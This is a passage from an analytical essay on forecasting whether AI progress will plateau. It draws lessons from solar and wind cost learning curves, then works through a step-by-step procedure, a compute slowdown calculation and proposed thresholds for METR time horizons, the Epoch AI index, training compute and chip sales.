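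Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and her co-authors think this was probably because policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. Wind specialists were also too pessimistic. By 2020 they expected costs in 2050 to be half what they had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021).

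These comparisons are a reason to start from the trend and ask the expert for evidence strong enough to depart from it. They don't test splitting, since the experts and the models both forecast the total cost. An expert may be more useful on a narrower question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much it has to be customised, and researchers convert the ratings into learning rates. In a check against past costs for three technologies, the projected ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. An AI researcher may be better at judging whether a particular training method still has room to improve than at predicting when progress will plateau.

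### When parts add error

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, forecast the cost of solar and wind electricity by separating the solar module or wind turbine from the other costs of building a power plant, such as installation and permits. Since 1990, both parts of the cost of solar have fallen by about 12% a year. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm haven't fallen. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and wind about $43, and the cost of wind will approach a floor of $35.

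For solar, a single learning curve for the total performs about as well as a model of the parts, as expected when the parts improve at the same rate. For wind, the forecasts differ because a single curve has no cost floor. Baumgärtner and Farmer repeated their wind forecast using only older data, and the results matched later costs within statistical error. But they consider the two global cost records too short to test the floor meaningfully, so it is still a forecast.

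The cost of installing wind turbines may have stayed flat because turbines got bigger. Bigger turbines made wind power cheaper but were harder to install, so progress in turbines held back progress in installation. If manufacturers stopped enlarging turbines, turbine costs might fall more slowly while installation costs began to fall. A forecaster who extrapolated each cost trend separately would miss both changes.

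Splitting a forecast into factors can also add error if the data on each factor are poor. With three factors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, splitting helps only if the forecaster knows each factor at least 2.4 times as precisely as the whole. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far less precise than that, since Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly gain runs from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's estimate for catching up with existing models is much higher than the familiar threefold, and one commenter thought MIRI's figure too high but threefold too low.

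Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency are also residuals, so multiplying them by compute recovers the original trend. Splitting the trend this way adds information only when the forecaster has a reason to expect one part's future to differ from its past.

Forecasters may also overlook parts that don't exist yet. A forecast based only on today's techniques and their limits will tend to show a plateau, because nobody can list the techniques that will replace them. But a part left out of the forecast can also slow progress, as construction costs did for coal power.

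### A procedure

The following steps put this evidence to use.

1. Name the metric, the rate and the date. "AI is levelling off" can't be checked, but "time horizons will grow less than twofold between now and the end of 2028" can. The choice matters because models don't improve evenly. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of ability and its mathematics tests, but not its software engineering tests. A score with a maximum is a poor choice, since it flattens even when progress continues.

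2. Extend the whole trend, with a range of error, and use it as the baseline. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues did this for home solar electricity, though material costs had recently pushed prices up. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. A forecast of 5 cents for 2030 would have meant much slower progress and still been within the range. The starting level needs care too. In the hotel data that Tessier and Armstrong studied, the first official estimates of each year's sales were off by 10.5%. Averaging them with a simple economic model cut this to 4.4% and made later forecasts 29–45% more accurate. METR's figures for the newest AI models are much less certain than that, so it is worth averaging them with other measures.

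3. Choose a few parts that someone measures separately. For AI these might be spending, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Where the records are long enough, hide the last few years of each and see how well the earlier years predict them. Don't split further without evidence that it helps. Baumgärtner and Farmer considered forecasting Chinese and Western wind turbines separately, but their data couldn't show which way was better, so they kept the simpler method.

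4. For each part, ask whether its gains can be repeated or happen only once, and what could replace it. Shorter number formats in chips, for example, run out near one bit. If the limit is measurable, estimate how many years away it is at the current rate. Then look for a rival method that is still behind but improving faster. If nobody can measure the limit, as with reinforcement learning, use a wide range of dates.

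5. Choose a rule for combining the parts. Costs add, the factors of effective compute multiply, and rival methods replace each other. In the electrolyser study *The structure of technological learning*, different but equally defensible cost models gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate. It is therefore worth trying at least two rules.

6. Decide how much each part would slow if another did. If the evidence is unclear, calculate the result both with no link and with a fully proportional one.

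7. Compare the result with the baseline. First let every part continue at its past rate. If the total doesn't match the past trend, the list has a gap or counts something twice. Then slow the part that is supposed to be running out. If the new forecast stays within the baseline's range of error, the claim will be hard to test. If it falls outside, say which assumption is responsible, since that is what people should argue about.

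### A worked slowdown

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.3 and higher spending a factor of about 3.5. If algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. If spending then stops rising, training compute still grows 1.3-fold a year, because the same money buys more computing.

If algorithmic progress is unaffected, effective compute grows 1.3 × 3 = 3.9-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, the share of the old pace that remains is

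(ln 1.3 + ln 3) / (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 1.36 / 2.60 ≈ 52%

If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, both terms shrink by the same factor. The share is then ln 1.3 / ln 4.5, or about 17%. The table also includes an intermediate case, based on estimates that algorithmic progress is a little under half as fast at small scale as at the scale of the leading models.

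| What happens to algorithmic progress | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Share of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | 3× | 3.9× | 52% |
| Keeps 44% of its pace | 1.6× | 2.1× | 29% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.2× | 1.6× | 17% |

The number of parts matters much less than the assumption about the link, which changes the answer by 35 to 42 percentage points whichever way compute is divided. If a forecaster split algorithmic efficiency into better algorithms and better data, each growing about 1.7-fold a year, the results would still be 52% and 17%. Splitting it into ten parts wouldn't change them either. Separating hardware from spending does help, because hardware keeps improving when spending stops. Without that split, the forecaster would assume that compute stopped growing altogether and get 42% and 0%.

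The link also determines how much uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters. If the compute slowdown doesn't affect algorithmic progress, overall progress continues at 43% of its old pace when efficiency doubles each year, and at 77% when it rises 50-fold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, overall progress falls to 17% of its old pace whatever the earlier rate of efficiency gain.

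In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithmic progress adjusts gradually to a new growth rate of compute, and more slowly when compute grows slowly. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the speed of research, progress would drop to 52% of its old pace as soon as spending stopped rising, to about 30% after a year, to 22% after three years, and eventually to 17%. For the first few months, the linked and unlinked cases would look much the same.

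METR's latest time horizon is about a working week, and horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach about ten working weeks in a year. If they slowed in step with effective compute, they would reach 3.3 weeks if algorithmic progress were unaffected and 1.5 weeks if it were fully linked to compute growth. These figures are rough, since much of the recent pace comes from rapid gains in reasoning. They also depend on the baseline. The older trend, a doubling every seven months, also gives 3.3 weeks, so a forecaster who used the longer record would see no slowdown if algorithmic progress were unaffected.

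None of these cases is a plateau. Even at 17% of the old pace, effective compute grows 1.6-fold a year. A forecaster who predicts a plateau from a spending freeze would also have to assume that hardware stops improving, or that each further gain in effective compute adds much less ability than before.

### What would count as a plateau?

A plateau lasts for years, so one disappointing release can't establish it. How long a forecaster has to wait depends on how noisy the measurements are. Suppose METR published a result for a new leading model every three months, and each was typically off by a factor of two in either direction. After one year, a slowdown to 52% of the current pace would be about 1.3 standard errors from no change, which could easily be chance. After two years, it would be about three standard errors. A slowdown to 17% would be about two standard errors from no change after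 one year and about five after two years.

Two years is therefore a reasonable period for testing a claim about overall ability. The table lists suggested thresholds for the next two years. They are matters of judgment, and people who disagree about the claim should settle on them before the data come in.

| Measure | Recent pace | Supports a plateau | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Less than doubles in two years | Grows tenfold or more in two years |
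| Epoch AI's index of ability | 14 points a year | Less than 3 points a year | 14 points a year or more |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× a year | Less than 1.5× a year | 4× a year or more |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | No growth for a year | 2× a year or more |

The threshold for time horizons, a tenfold increase in two years, roughly matches the older trend of doubling every seven months. If training compute grew less than 1.5-fold a year, it would be growing no faster than hardware price-performance, so spending would have stalled. The lower bound of fourfold is the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the current growth rate. Results between the thresholds would suggest a slowdown or leave the question open.

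Time horizons and the index measure AI's overall ability, while training compute and chip sales measure parts that contribute to it. Slower chip sales would be an early warning, because developers need time to turn new chips into trained models, but they wouldn't establish a plateau if ability kept rising. From mid-2024 to early 2026, most of OpenAI's base models barely improved, yet time horizons grew faster than before, largely because of reasoning training. The case for a plateau is strong when at least two measures of ability flatten, a part reaches a measurable limit, and no replacement for that part is catching up.

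Some apparent signs of a plateau aren't evidence of one. Training compute can fall while a company moves its chips to reinforcement learning or to serving customers. METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models, so unless it adds longer ones, a flat trend in its results could reflect the limits of the test.

A structural break test, which checks whether two lines with different slopes fit a record much better than one line does, can help once there are enough data. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies this test to the cost of reaching orbit. The result suggests that since about 2010 launch costs have fallen faster for each doubling of the payload sent to space, and 15 years of data after that date support it. METR's record begins in 2019, and a slowdown that began in 2027 would have only two years of data behind it by 2029. Someone who tries every possible date for a break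 will sometimes find a convincing one by chance, so the test must allow for that search, and it is better to name the date before looking at the data.
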